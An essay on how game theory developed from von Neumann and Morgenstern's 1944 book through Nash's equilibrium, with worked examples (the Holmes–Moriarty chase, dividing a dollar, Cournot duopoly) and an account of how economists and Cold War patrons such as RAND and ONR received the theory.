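# How game theory became a paradigm: RAND, Cold War patronage and the long road into economics

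## What a theory of games was in 1944

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Examples include chess, poker, price wars, auctions and arms races. The field dates from 1944, when the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann and the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book was 625 pages long and sold for ten dollars when Copeland (1945) reviewed it for American mathematicians.

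Reviewers praised the book, but economists hardly used it. American military agencies paid for most of the theory's early growth, then found it of little help with their own problems. Economists made it a central tool only around 1980. That delay matters to anyone who funds theory before it has users, as some funders now do with mathematical work on AI agents.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with Robinson Crusoe, a favourite figure in economics textbooks. Crusoe knows his goods and his wants, controls nearly everything that affects him, and can use probabilities for the rest, such as the weather, so he faces an ordinary maximum problem. When a person trades with others, the result also depends on what they do, and he cannot treat their choices like the weather because they are taking his choices into account. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the trader's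 problem "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems", and wrote that classical mathematics nowhere dealt with it.

A *game* is their model of such a position. Von Neumann had already defined it in a German paper of 1928, *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Games of Strategy"). Kjeldsen (2001) follows that paper's mathematics line by line in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. To specify a game, one lists the events that chance decides and the events that players decide, with the possible outcomes of each. One gives the odds for each chance event and, for every other event, states which player decides it and what that player knows at that moment. A rule then assigns each player a *payoff*, a number that measures what the result is worth to that player. In a *zero-sum game* the payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever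 one side gains the other loses.

A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation the game can bring. A strategy for chess would list a reply to every position, so "attack on the king's side" does not qualify. This definition greatly simplifies the mathematics. Because the plans already contain every reaction, the players can choose them at the start, each without knowing the other's choice. Von Neumann also removed chance events by replacing each uncertain payoff with its average. Any finite game for two players then reduces to a table, with one player's strategies as the rows, the other's as the columns, and a payoff in each cell. The table for chess is too large to write out, but it exists, so theorems about such tables also apply to chess.

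### Utility as a number that ranks gambles

Most economists of the 1940s held that utility, the satisfaction a person gets from something, could only be ranked. One could observe that someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, but not by how much, so it was unclear why a player should care about an average payoff.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived numbers from such preferences by using gambles. Suppose this person can choose between a cup of coffee for certain and a glass that will hold tea with probability α and milk otherwise. We adjust α until the person is indifferent between the two. If milk has the value 0 and tea the value 1, coffee then has the value α. If α is 0.7, for example, the person's choices alone show that they rank coffee closer to tea than to milk.

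Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the assumptions behind this procedure as axioms. The person can compare any two prospects, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. A gamble between two unequal things ranks somewhere between them. Even a wonderful or terrible prospect loses its influence once its probability is small enough. Only the final odds of a lottery matter, not the number of stages used to reach them. These axioms imply that every outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the proof in the second edition, in 1947.

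In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a real person may be unable to compare some prospects, and that their utility axioms leave no room for a liking or dislike of gambling as such. The axioms also give no way to compare one person's utility with another's. For the book's main argument, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everybody wants money, or something equally divisible and transferable.

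### A game without a safe choice

The 1944 book gives a numerical solution to Morgenstern's favourite example of two people trying to outguess each other. Sherlock Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. His enemy Professor Moriarty follows on a faster train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man must choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Moriarty's payoffs; Holmes's are the same numbers with the sign reversed.

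| | Holmes goes on to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes on to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes. He loses 50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and the chase counts as a draw if Holmes leaves the train at Canterbury while Moriarty rushes past.

Suppose first that each man must pick one station and fears that the other will guess his choice. If Moriarty picks Dover he gets at least 0, and if he picks Canterbury he may get −50, so the most he can guarantee himself is 0. Holmes may lose 100 at either station. This leaves the outcome open between 0 and 100. The table has no *saddle point*, a cell that is both the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, from which neither player has reason to move. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But then Moriarty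 should stop there too, in which case Holmes should go on to Dover, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's way out was the *mixed strategy*, a choice among strategies made at random with fixed probabilities. Let Moriarty go to Dover with probability p. There are two cases:

- If Holmes goes to Dover, Moriarty's average payoff is 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50.
- If Holmes gets off at Canterbury, it is 0p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 100p.

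The first quantity rises with p and the second falls. Moriarty wants to maximize the lower of the two, which he does by making them equal: 150p − 50 = 100 − 100p, so p = 3/5. Both cases then give him 40. A fair coin would guarantee him only 25.

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, Moriarty averages 100q by going to Dover himself and −50q + 100(1 − q), or 100 − 150q, by stopping at Canterbury. Holmes wants to make the higher of these averages as low as possible. He does so at q = 2/5, where the two are equal, and the figure is again 40. Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of 40 and Holmes can prevent him from averaging more, so the gap between 0 and 100 has closed to a single number, the *value* of the game.

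The *minimax theorem* states that this always happens. Write g(i, j) for the payoff to the first player when he uses his strategy i against the second player's strategy j. If the players mix with probabilities x and y, the average payoff h(x, y) is the sum of g(i, j)·xᵢ·yⱼ over all pairs of strategies. Von Neumann proved that, for every finite two-person zero-sum game,

max over x of min over y of h(x, y) = min over y of max over x of h(x, y).

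The left side is what the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the level to which the second can hold him.

This understandably satisfied him as an account of rational play. In the opening chapter of the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern demanded that a solution specify what a player should do in every situation, including those that arise only from another player's irrationality, and that it give a single figure for the least a rational player can get. Minimax play meets both demands. It also ends the chain of guesses, because Moriarty would gain nothing from knowing Holmes's odds as long as Holmes kept the result of the draw secret. Leonard (2009), in *New Light on von Neumann*, quotes the 1928 paper on this point: "it makes no difference which of the two players is the better psychologist".

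Kjeldsen notes that critics have found the solution too defensive, and the train chase supports them. If Holmes mistakenly always goes to Dover, Moriarty's three-to-two mixture still gives him an average of 40, when going straight to Dover would give him 100. Using averages is also awkward here, because von Neumann and Morgenstern read probabilities as long-run frequencies and Holmes takes the train only once. A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only two players with exactly opposed interests, which is rare in economic life. For larger games, von Neumann and Morgenstern built a theory of coalitions that generally gave a set of possible divisions instead of a single value.

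### Borel, von Neumann and Morgenstern

Others had treated games this way before von Neumann. The French mathematician Émile Borel published notes on them from 1921, with clear definitions of pure and mixed strategies. According to Kjeldsen, Borel showed that a player in a symmetric game can always protect himself when there are three or five strategies, but long believed that this would fail for larger numbers. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus had studied the pursuit of a fleeing ship. According to Nakayama's *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*, neither man anticipated the minimax equality. Von Neumann presented his work at Göttingen in December 1926 and learned of Borel's notes only while correcting the proofs of his paper. When the mathematician Maurice Fréchet credited Borel in 1953 with founding game theory, von Neumann answered that "there could be no theory of games on these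 bases without" the minimax theorem.

After 1928 von Neumann left the subject alone for about a decade. Leonard links his return to the collapse of the European world he came from, and sees the new mathematics of society as a response to that loss. The letters Leonard quotes show that von Neumann was absorbed by politics in those years. The idea that politics shaped his mathematics is attractive, but it is an inference. Morgenstern came to the same problem from economics. In a 1928 book on forecasting he had argued that people react to predictions about themselves, so perfect foresight among several people leads to endless attempts to outguess one another, as with Holmes and Moriarty. He came to Princeton in 1938, and in 1940 the two men began a joint paper that grew into the book. Late in 1941 Morgenstern happened to find a simpler proof of the minimax theorem, by the Frenchman Jean Ville,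 in a library. Von Neumann then recast his own proof in terms of linear inequalities, a change that would later connect game theory to military planning.

### The patrons

Three American organisations recur in the later history. The Applied Mathematics Panel, which the government set up in 1942 under the mathematician Warren Weaver, gave university mathematicians contracts for wartime problems such as aiming guns and bombs. RAND, in Santa Monica, began in 1946 as an Army Air Forces project at the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which Congress created in 1946, became a major funder of postwar American mathematics. Weintraub's *Game Theory and Cold War Rationality* (2016) names RAND and ONR among the places where mathematicians, economists and psychologists worked out a new idea of rationality as a set of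 rules that people could apply without judgment.

### What would make it a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He meant an achievement that a group of researchers accepts as the model for further work. From it they learn which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like, and students absorb it by working through standard examples more than by memorising rules. Once researchers have a paradigm, they stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles. Kuhn had used the word both for everything a scientific community shares and for the model solutions in particular, and he later separated the two meanings.

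The idea suggests four tests for game theory. Its practitioners should share a *solution concept*, a rule for deciding which outcomes of a game count as rational or stable. They should form a community that trains its own successors, with textbooks, students and jobs for those students. People outside that community should accept some applications as useful. And the theory should predict successfully. Kuhn's term does not strictly require successful prediction, since a group can share problems and methods for decades without forecasting much, but von Neumann and Morgenstern demanded it themselves. They expected a mathematical science to start with cases where nobody doubts the answer, move on to harder ones, and reach "the field of real success" only with genuine prediction.

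In 1944 game theory had an agreed solution for two-person zero-sum games, but almost nobody besides its authors was working on other kinds of games. The Nobel Prize that marked the theory's acceptance in economics came fifty years after *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Weintraub warns against economists' habit of presenting their field's history as a straight line from one result to the next, and the dates alone do not show that any event caused a later one.

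| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Von Neumann publishes the minimax theorem |
| 1944 | *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* appears |
| 1946 | Congress creates ONR; Project RAND begins |
| 1947 | George Dantzig formulates linear programming (finding the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints) and a method for solving such problems |
| 1950 | John Nash defines his equilibrium for players who make no binding agreements |
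| 1957 | R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa publish *Games and Decisions*, a critical survey of the field |
| 1965 | Reinhard Selten begins to rule out equilibria that rest on empty threats |
| 1967–68 | John Harsanyi extends the theory to players who lack information about one another |
| Around 1980 | Game theory becomes a central tool of economics |
| 1994 | Nash, Harsanyi and Selten share the Nobel Prize in economics |

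## How the 1944 book was received, 1944 to 1950

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* came out in September 1944 to long and mostly warm reviews. The mathematician Harold Kuhn (not Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about paradigms) later listed a dozen reviews published between 1945 and 1950. According to Case's *An Instant Classic Revisited* (2004), they averaged more than fourteen pages and appeared in leading journals. Kuhn also noticed that none of these reviewers ever did research in game theory, which their reservations about the book help to explain.

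### What the reviewers said

Copeland, writing for mathematicians, thought posterity might rank the book among "the major scientific achievements of the first half of the twentieth century" if von Neumann and Morgenstern had succeeded in making economics an exact science. Herbert Simon, then a young political scientist, told sociologists that the results were "infinitely more impressive" than those of earlier attempts to bring mathematics into their field. But he thought von Neumann exaggerated the failure of mathematics in economics, where calculus had produced most of the gains of the previous fifty years. MacTutor's *John von Neumann books*, an online collection, has long extracts from about fifteen reviews, including Simon's.

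Leonid Hurwicz gave economists the most careful assessment of the book, in the *American Economic Review* in 1945. He admired its "audacity of vision" and thought its possibilities might lead economists to rebuild much of their theory, but added that "to a large extent they are only potentialities" (quoted in Siegfried, *A Beautiful Math*, 2006). As an example of what was wrong with existing theory, Hurwicz pointed to the usual assumption that a firm knows how its sales depend on its price, which requires it to know how its rivals will behave. In a second review, in 1948, he compared this to a theory of poker in which each player already knows the others' strategies.

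Jacob Marschak, who directed research at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, a centre of mathematical economics, was warmer still. He ended his 1946 review by saying that ten more such books would assure the progress of economics. Richard Stone of Cambridge explained the theory to readers of the *Economic Journal* in 1948. Carl Kaysen was cooler in his review, "A Revolution in Economic Theory?". The economist Martin Shubik, who went to Princeton as a student in 1949, remembered Kaysen as someone who had questioned the worth of game theory in economics. He recalled this in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (Shubik 2017), a memoir he first wrote some forty years after the events.

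Reviewers in other fields had more practical complaints. The statistician Emil Gumbel warned that "page after page full of formulae" would discourage readers, and that the approach was purely static. Von Neumann and Morgenstern agreed that it was "thoroughly static", but argued that a theory of change had to wait until someone understood the static case. Maurice Kendall, another statistician, wanted to see the economic side developed further. Louis Kattsoff counted about 100 pages on economics out of 625 and thought anyone looking for a detailed analysis of economic problems would be "largely disappointed". In the Marxist journal *Science & Society*, Louis Weisner objected that the theory had nothing to offer on production, crises or unemployment. All four reviews are in the MacTutor collection.

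Fewer people had worked through the book than the number of reviews suggests. Rowland's 1946 notice in *Nature*, for example, opens with three sentences that match the start of Kendall's earlier review almost word for word.

The *New York Times* also covered the book in 1946. Siegfried says the story ran on the front page, but Case says it ran on the first page of the book section, on 10 March. Case adds that the reporter paraphrased one of the academic reviews, and that the first edition sold out soon afterwards.

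### What economists did with it

Most of the people who took the theory further in these years were not economists. Edward Elgar's anthology *The Foundations of Game Theory* includes papers from 1945 and 1946 by the statistician Abraham Wald and the mathematicians Irving Kaplansky and Lynn Loomis. For economics in the same decade, it has two articles by Morgenstern himself, from 1948 and 1949, followed by Hurwicz's "What Has Happened to the Theory of Games", from 1953. Other economists may have tried, since an anthology is a selection. Wald had an immediate use for the theory because he could treat statistical inference as a two-person zero-sum game. He also reviewed both editions of the book for *Mathematical Reviews*, which makes him an exception to Kuhn's remark about reviewers.

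Even Princeton's economists, who had Morgenstern as a colleague, showed little interest. Shubik arrived in the autumn of 1949, determined to study game theory, and was one of four students in Morgenstern's seminar. Three more people on Morgenstern's research project were "somewhat interested". When von Neumann lectured on his model of economic growth, most of the economists could hardly keep from yawning. The mathematics department, by contrast, ran a major research seminar on games, and Shubik lists more than twenty people there who worked on them. The university's press had demanded an outside subsidy of $4,000 before it would risk publishing the book, although Shubik concedes that the manuscript was extremely large.

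Shubik also recorded the best-known sceptical remark of the period. Jacob Viner, one of the department's most eminent members, said that if game theory could not even solve chess, it could hardly help with economic life, which is much more complicated. Shubik calls this Viner's "favorite comment", but he wrote it down decades later and had been on the other side of the argument. He warns that his memoir is "undoubtedly biased", though he checked it against his diaries and with two colleagues. The remark is good evidence of the mood at Princeton but weaker evidence of Viner's considered opinion.

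The objection has some force in any case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could prove that chess has a best way to play, but they could not find it in practice. W. Edwards Deming, reviewing the book for statisticians, even denied that chess was a game, arguing that perfect players would know the result in advance. Viner could reasonably have replied that businessmen are not perfect players. But economists also used models of competition without being able to compute a whole economy, so the inability to solve chess was not a reason to reject game theory in particular.

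Paul Samuelson, the leading American theorist of his generation, called the book "a work of genius", according to Case, and wrote that it had accomplished "everything except what it started out to do—namely, revolutionize economic theory". The wording is not in doubt, but it dates from the 1960s, so it is evidence of how things had turned out by then, not of what Samuelson thought in 1945. The only evidence from the 1940s is von Neumann's opinion of Samuelson, which Morgenstern recorded in his diary on 8 October 1947 and Weintraub quotes: "even in 30 years he won't absorb game theory". Von Neumann made this remark privately and in annoyance, and it does not show what Samuelson had read.

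### What readers had to accept beyond two players

The minimax theorem covers two players with opposed interests. To extend it to larger games, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated any *coalition*, a group of players who agree to act together, as one player. If a group S forms and everyone else combines against it, the game becomes a two-person zero-sum game, so it has a value, v(S), the total S can guarantee its members. The list of these values for every possible group is the game's *characteristic function*, and the rest of the theory uses only that list.

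Economists hesitated over the theory of coalitions partly because it assumes that players can make binding agreements and pay one another in something that everyone values at a constant rate. Shubik calls this means of payment a "magic substance" and recalls that in the 1950s most economists thought that assuming it existed made the theory virtually useless to them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had adopted the assumption to simplify the calculations.

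Economic life is also not zero-sum, since trade and production can make everyone better off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with this by adding a fictitious player, who receives whatever makes the total come to zero. Copeland showed the trouble this causes with a game in which two people each choose 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each gains 1/2; otherwise each loses 1. Both should therefore choose 1. The fictitious player then loses 1, but he gains 2 if either of them chooses 2, so he would pay one of them to do so. Copeland concluded that one has to pick a solution that keeps the fictitious player out of the bargaining.

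The example also shows a difficulty with v(S). A real player on his own has the value −1, because the other could make him lose 1 by choosing 2. But the other would then also lose 1, when he could have gained 1/2. The value of a coalition therefore depends on assuming that outsiders will hurt it however much they lose themselves. This assumption is natural in a zero-sum game, where whatever hurts one side helps the other, but strange in a market.

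### Dividing a dollar among three people

Suppose that three players, A, B and C, can have a dollar if any two of them agree on how to split it. Any pair has the value 1, because it can get the whole dollar, and a single player has the value 0. A division is a list of three shares that add up to 1, such as (1/2, 1/2, 0).

One division *dominates* another if some group of players all prefer it and can secure their shares in it without anyone else's help. Here the group has to be a pair. Suppose A and B have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0). C can offer A sixty cents and keep forty, and both prefer the result, (0.6, 0, 0.4). B, who now has nothing, can offer C an even split, (0, 1/2, 1/2), which B and C prefer. Then A can make one of them a better offer. This can continue forever, because in every division at least one pair of players holds less than a dollar between them, and both could get more by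 splitting the whole dollar.

Since no division is safe from all others, von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a safe *set* of divisions. Their solution, which later writers call a *stable set*, has to meet two conditions:

- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division inside dominates it.

The three even splits, (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), form such a set. If we move from one of them to another, one player gains, one loses and one stays the same, so no pair prefers the move. In any division outside the set, at least two players have less than half a dollar, because if two players had half or more, they would have exactly half each and the division would be in the set. Two players who have less than half can form a pair and take half each.

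Copeland explained that people might keep to such a set because, after seeing many coalitions form and collapse, they come to trust certain divisions. A would like C's offer of sixty cents but refuses it, knowing that B and C may then combine and leave A with nothing. Copeland described the set as "an institution or a morality arising from enlightened self interest". If the even splits were the only stable set, the theory would at least predict that two people will share the dollar equally, though not which two.

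But there are infinitely many other stable sets. Give C a fixed amount c, which may be anything from zero up to but not including half a dollar, and let A and B divide the rest in every possible way:

(a, 1 − c − a, c), where a runs from 0 to 1 − c.

No pair can prefer one of these divisions to another, because C always gets the same and A gains only what B loses. For divisions outside the set there are two cases:

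- If C gets more than c, A and B together have less than 1 − c. Some division in the set gives both of them more, and they can secure it without C.
- If C gets less than c, then A or B must have less than 1 − c. If both had at least that much, their shares would come to at least 2 − 2c, which is more than the whole dollar when c is below one half. C and the player with less than 1 − c can therefore agree on c for C and 1 − c for the other.

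So this is also a stable set. If c is ten cents, A and B might split the other ninety equally, or A might take all ninety. The fixed share could also go to A or B instead. Copeland found these solutions "unnatural and difficult to interpret", although he needed one of them to keep the fictitious player out of his example.

No single result could count against the theory, because every possible division of a dollar among three people belongs to some stable set. In any division, somebody has less than half, and the division belongs to the stable set that fixes that person's share at its current amount. This is true even if A takes the whole dollar. Several results from the same group could count against the theory if one assumed that the group kept to a single convention. For example, (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4) can't belong to the same stable set, because the second dominates the first.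 But one would still have to learn the convention from the group, since the theory gives no way to work it out.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not regard this as a defect. They thought the usual idea of a solution as a single number or list of numbers was too narrow for social life, where different customs can be stable under the same physical conditions. Shubik believed that von Neumann held this view more strongly than Morgenstern. The position is respectable in sociology, but it did not help economists who wanted to know the price at which two traders would deal.

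Games with four or more players were worse, because the characteristic function can take many different forms. Copeland called the number of possibilities "almost bewildering". Von Neumann and Morgenstern also could not prove that every game has a stable set, and they admitted that a game without one would call for a fundamental change in the theory. Princeton's mathematicians trusted von Neumann's guess that there was no such game until William Lucas published a counterexample in 1968. In the meantime they found stable sets so odd that, according to Shubik, one could write one's signature as part of the set.

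### Why economists took the utility axioms

Economists did use one part of the book, the derivation of numerical utility from choices among gambles. It bore on their existing dispute over whether utility could be measured at all. The historian Paul Erickson, whose work Weintraub reviews, calls utility theory "a key point of entry" to the book for economists, including those who disliked it. The proof in the second edition made entry easier. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had also planned appendices on the location of industries and on games for four and five players, but gave them up because of "the pressure of other work".

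The axioms were also useful for analyzing one person's choices under risk, with no opponent, coalition or stable set. Suppose a woman owns $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of losing $75,000 of it in a fire, and her choices among gambles fit a utility equal to the square root of her wealth in thousands of dollars. Without insurance, her average utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, which is the utility of having $90,250 for certain. She should therefore pay up to $9,750 for full insurance, although her average loss is only $7,500.

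Marschak was one economist who took this route. He had written on risk in monetary theory in 1938, so he already had a use for such a tool. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, the 1944 book led him to write his well-known 1950 exposition of the axioms of choice under uncertainty. Others had doubts about the axioms. William Baumol, then at Princeton, questioned the assumption of measurable utility, and Wald pointed out which axiom would probably have to change if people enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake. The people in these arguments were using the idea, or at least thought it worth correcting.

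Although von Neumann and Morgenstern had begun by arguing that economic life is not an ordinary maximum problem, economists adopted only their better account of what a single person maximizes.

### Explanations for the cool reception

Many reviewers blamed the mathematics. The book required no calculus, but it did require patience with set theory and long proofs, and few economists had any practice with these. The economist Debreu found that less than 3 per cent of the refereed pages in the 1940 volume of the *American Economic Review* contained even simple mathematical expressions. This lack of practice is enough to explain why most economists did not read the book, but not why Hurwicz, Marschak and Stone, who could all follow the theory of games, did not make it their subject. Mathematical economists were also growing fast in number. By Debreu's count of pages in their main journals, output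 more than doubled every nine years between 1944 and 1977. Some of them soon used fixed-point theorems that came out of von Neumann's work to prove results about competitive markets.

The book's tone can't have helped. Weintraub stresses that Morgenstern despised the standard economics of his day and von Neumann its mathematics. Reviewers noticed this, and Tibor Barna, in the London journal *Economica*, called the book an "outright condemnation" of the mathematical methods economists used. Morgenstern (1949) introduced the subject to readers of *Scientific American* in *The Theory of Games*, which ran under the claim that the new approach "already has shown its superiority to classical economic theory". According to Shubik, Morgenstern's colleagues at Princeton found him something of an inconvenience. But the published reviews are generous, and there is little direct evidence that anyone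 rejected the theory because he felt insulted. The more practical difficulty was that von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted economists to put aside calculus, which was still giving them results, for methods that had given them very few.

The lack of results seems to me the best explanation, and it follows from the mathematics above. The theory gave definite answers for two-person zero-sum games, but economists had few such games to study. For markets and cartels it gave families of solutions. The book's economic chapters cover a market with one buyer and one seller and a market with two buyers and one seller. In the first, the solution is a range of possible bargains, which the economist F. Y. Edgeworth had essentially described in 1881. An economist who worked through 600 pages to reach it would have found a known result restated in new terms. Erickson calls the theory as it stood in 1944 "less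 a secure achievement than a promissory note", which seems right.

This would also explain why the mathematicians at Princeton were much keener than the economists. They didn't need the theory to forecast prices, and whether every game has a stable set was an excellent problem for them, whatever the answer meant for economics. Shubik puts more weight on the character of the two departments, and remembers the economists as conservative and incurious about new ideas of any kind. He may be right about Princeton, but the reviewers elsewhere were curious about the theory and did not use it either.

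## Nash's equilibrium and why economists ignored it

The theory of coalitions gave too many answers for three players, and nobody could prove that it gave any answer for every larger game. John Nash found an alternative soon after he entered Princeton's mathematics department in September 1948, aged twenty. His letter of recommendation had read only "This man is a genius", as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, the record of a seminar held in the week of his Nobel Prize. Fourteen months after he arrived, the National Academy of Sciences received his note of less than two pages containing his main result, from work that the Atomic Energy Commission had paid for.

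Nash left coalitions out. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, the published version of his doctoral thesis, assumed that each player acts independently, "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". He then asked which combinations of strategies would give nobody a reason to move. Write s for a list of strategies, one per player, and uᵢ(s) for the average payoff it gives player i. The list is an *equilibrium point*, now called a Nash equilibrium, if for every player i and every other strategy tᵢ that player i could use,

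uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s with tᵢ in place of player i's strategy).

Each player's strategy is therefore a best reply to the strategies of the others. The condition covers only changes by one player at a time, so two players who changed strategies together might both gain.

### Two firms that cannot trust each other

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot had analyzed a market with two sellers, a *duopoly*, in 1838. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. If firm 1 makes q₁ and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂). For a given q₂, these earnings are zero when q₁ is 0 or 120 − q₂ and highest halfway between, so firm 1's best reply is (120 − q₂)/2. By the same reasoning, firm 2's best reply is (120 − q₁)/2. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both make 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

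The firms could earn more. A single owner would make 60 units, sell them at 60 each and earn 3,600, so if each firm made 30 units, they would earn 1,800 apiece. But if firm 2 keeps to 30, firm 1's best reply is to make 45.

| Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Price | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

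Von Neumann and Morgenstern would have treated the two firms as a coalition and asked how they would divide the 3,600. Nash's condition rules out that outcome unless something other than goodwill holds the firms to it.

### The 1950 proof

The definition would be of little use if many games had no equilibrium. Nash (1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may mix their strategies.

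The train chase shows how the proof works. Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p and Holmes with probability q, so each pair (p, q) is a point in a square. Moriarty's best reply is to go to Dover for certain if q is above 2/5 and to stop at Canterbury for certain if q is below 2/5. If q is exactly 2/5, every p is equally good. Holmes's best reply is to go to Dover if p is below 3/5 and to get off at Canterbury if p is above 3/5. If p is exactly 3/5, every q is equally good. Each point in the square therefore has a set of points made up of best replies to it. Nash said that these points *counter* the first one, and he defined an equilibrium as a point that counters itself.

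Nash needed two facts about the sets of best replies. The first is that they are *convex*, meaning they contain everything between any two of their members. If two strategies both give a player the highest average payoff against what the others are doing, any mixture of the two does too. When q is 2/5, for instance, every p from 0 to 1 is a best reply for Moriarty.

The second fact is that the mapping from points to their best replies has a *closed graph*. If a sequence of points approaches P, and a sequence of corresponding best replies approaches Q, then Q is a best reply to P. This is because payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities, so a strategy that is at least as good as every alternative along the sequence cannot be worse than one of them at the limit. Dover is Moriarty's best reply as q falls towards 2/5, and it is still one of his best replies at 2/5.

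In 1941 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani had proved a theorem about such mappings. If a mapping assigns a non-empty convex subset of a closed, bounded and convex set to each point of that set, and the graph of the mapping is closed, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. The combinations of mixed strategies form such a set, since they are lists of probabilities. Some combination therefore counters itself, which completes the proof. The train chase has only one such combination, p = 3/5 and q = 2/5, the same odds that von Neumann's theorem gives. Without mixing it would have none, because the table has no saddle point.

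The proof gives no method for finding the equilibrium. It also does not directly cover the duopoly, because a firm that can make any quantity has infinitely many strategies. The equations above give the equilibrium in that case.

In the 1951 article, Nash replaced Kakutani's theorem with an older one by L. E. J. Brouwer, which says that a continuous transformation of such a set into itself leaves some point where it was. Nash's transformation adds weight to any pure strategy that would do better than the player's current mixture, in proportion to the gain, and then scales the weights to add up to one again. At an equilibrium, no pure strategy would do better, so the weights stay the same. Conversely, suppose the transformation leaves every player's weights the same. Among the pure strategies a player is using, at least one does no better than the mixture as a whole, so it gets no extra weight.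 If any other strategy got extra weight, the scaling would reduce the weight on this one. Since the weights stayed the same, no strategy got extra weight, so no player could gain by changing.

### What Nash's definition made possible

Nash's definition and proof apply to any number of players, whether or not their payoffs add up to zero. He needed neither the fictitious player nor Shubik's "magic substance", because he never compared one player's payoff with another's or added them together. For two-person zero-sum games, Nash's equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies that von Neumann had found.

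Nash also proposed a way to analyze cases in which people do make agreements. He suggested treating the negotiation as part of a larger noncooperative game, with offers, threats and refusals as moves, and then looking for that game's equilibria. Game theorists call this the *Nash program*. It replaces a dispute about which divisions are reasonable with a question about what the bargainers can do.

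Nash carried it out for two people in 1953. Suppose each names a share of a dollar. If the shares total no more than a dollar, each gets what he named, and otherwise both get nothing. Any two shares that add up to a dollar are an equilibrium, since a player who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would only get less. This is no more precise than the stable sets, which also allowed every division. Nash then supposed that the players are slightly unsure whether two demands will fit, with the chance of success dropping quickly once the demands pass the limit. As this uncertainty approaches zero, the equilibria converge on the division that maximizes the product of the two players' utilities.

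If both players' utility equals the money they receive, they split the dollar evenly. If one player's utility is instead the square root of the money, we maximize the product of the utilities, √x · (1 − x), where x is that player's share, and that player gets only a third. Nash had already derived the same rule from four general conditions on a fair settlement, in work he began as an undergraduate before he knew that game theory existed.

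*Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson 1999) uses an example from Stone's 1948 review to show what economists stood to gain from Nash's equilibrium. Two people want to buy the same object. One is willing to pay more for it, and the other knows more about what such objects sell for. Stone followed von Neumann and Morgenstern and asked which coalitions would form. Buyers in a coalition act as one and have no reason to hide anything from each other, so the difference in their knowledge no longer matters. If each buyer instead decides for himself what to say while they arrange their bids, the informed one may mislead the other, who should expect this. Nobody worked out this problem in 1951, but economists of the 1970s and 1980s would find many of the same kind.

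### Von Neumann's dismissal and his reasons

In 1949 Nash went to see von Neumann, who was then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to explain his idea. Von Neumann is supposed to have cut him off, saying "That's trivial, you know. That's just a fixed point theorem." The story comes from Sylvia Nasar's 1998 biography of Nash. According to *Princeton in 1950*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Theory Through Examples* (2014), Nasar based it on an interview with Harold Kuhn, a fellow graduate student of Nash's. Kuhn was recalling the story decades later, and he presumably heard it from Nash or von Neumann, the only two people in it.

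Nash's own memories broadly agree with it. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth 2004) reports that he told one of its authors that von Neumann was a "European gentleman" but not enthusiastic about Nash's approach. The LitCharts study guide to *A Beautiful Mind* also quotes his later joke that he had been "playing a non-cooperative game in relation to von Neumann" instead of trying to join his coalition.

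The remark was a fair description of the proof. Von Neumann had used a fixed-point theorem on a problem of economic growth in the 1930s, and Kakutani devised his own theorem to improve on von Neumann's argument. But the minimax theorem also follows from a fixed-point theorem, so the ease of the proof is a poor guide to the idea's value.

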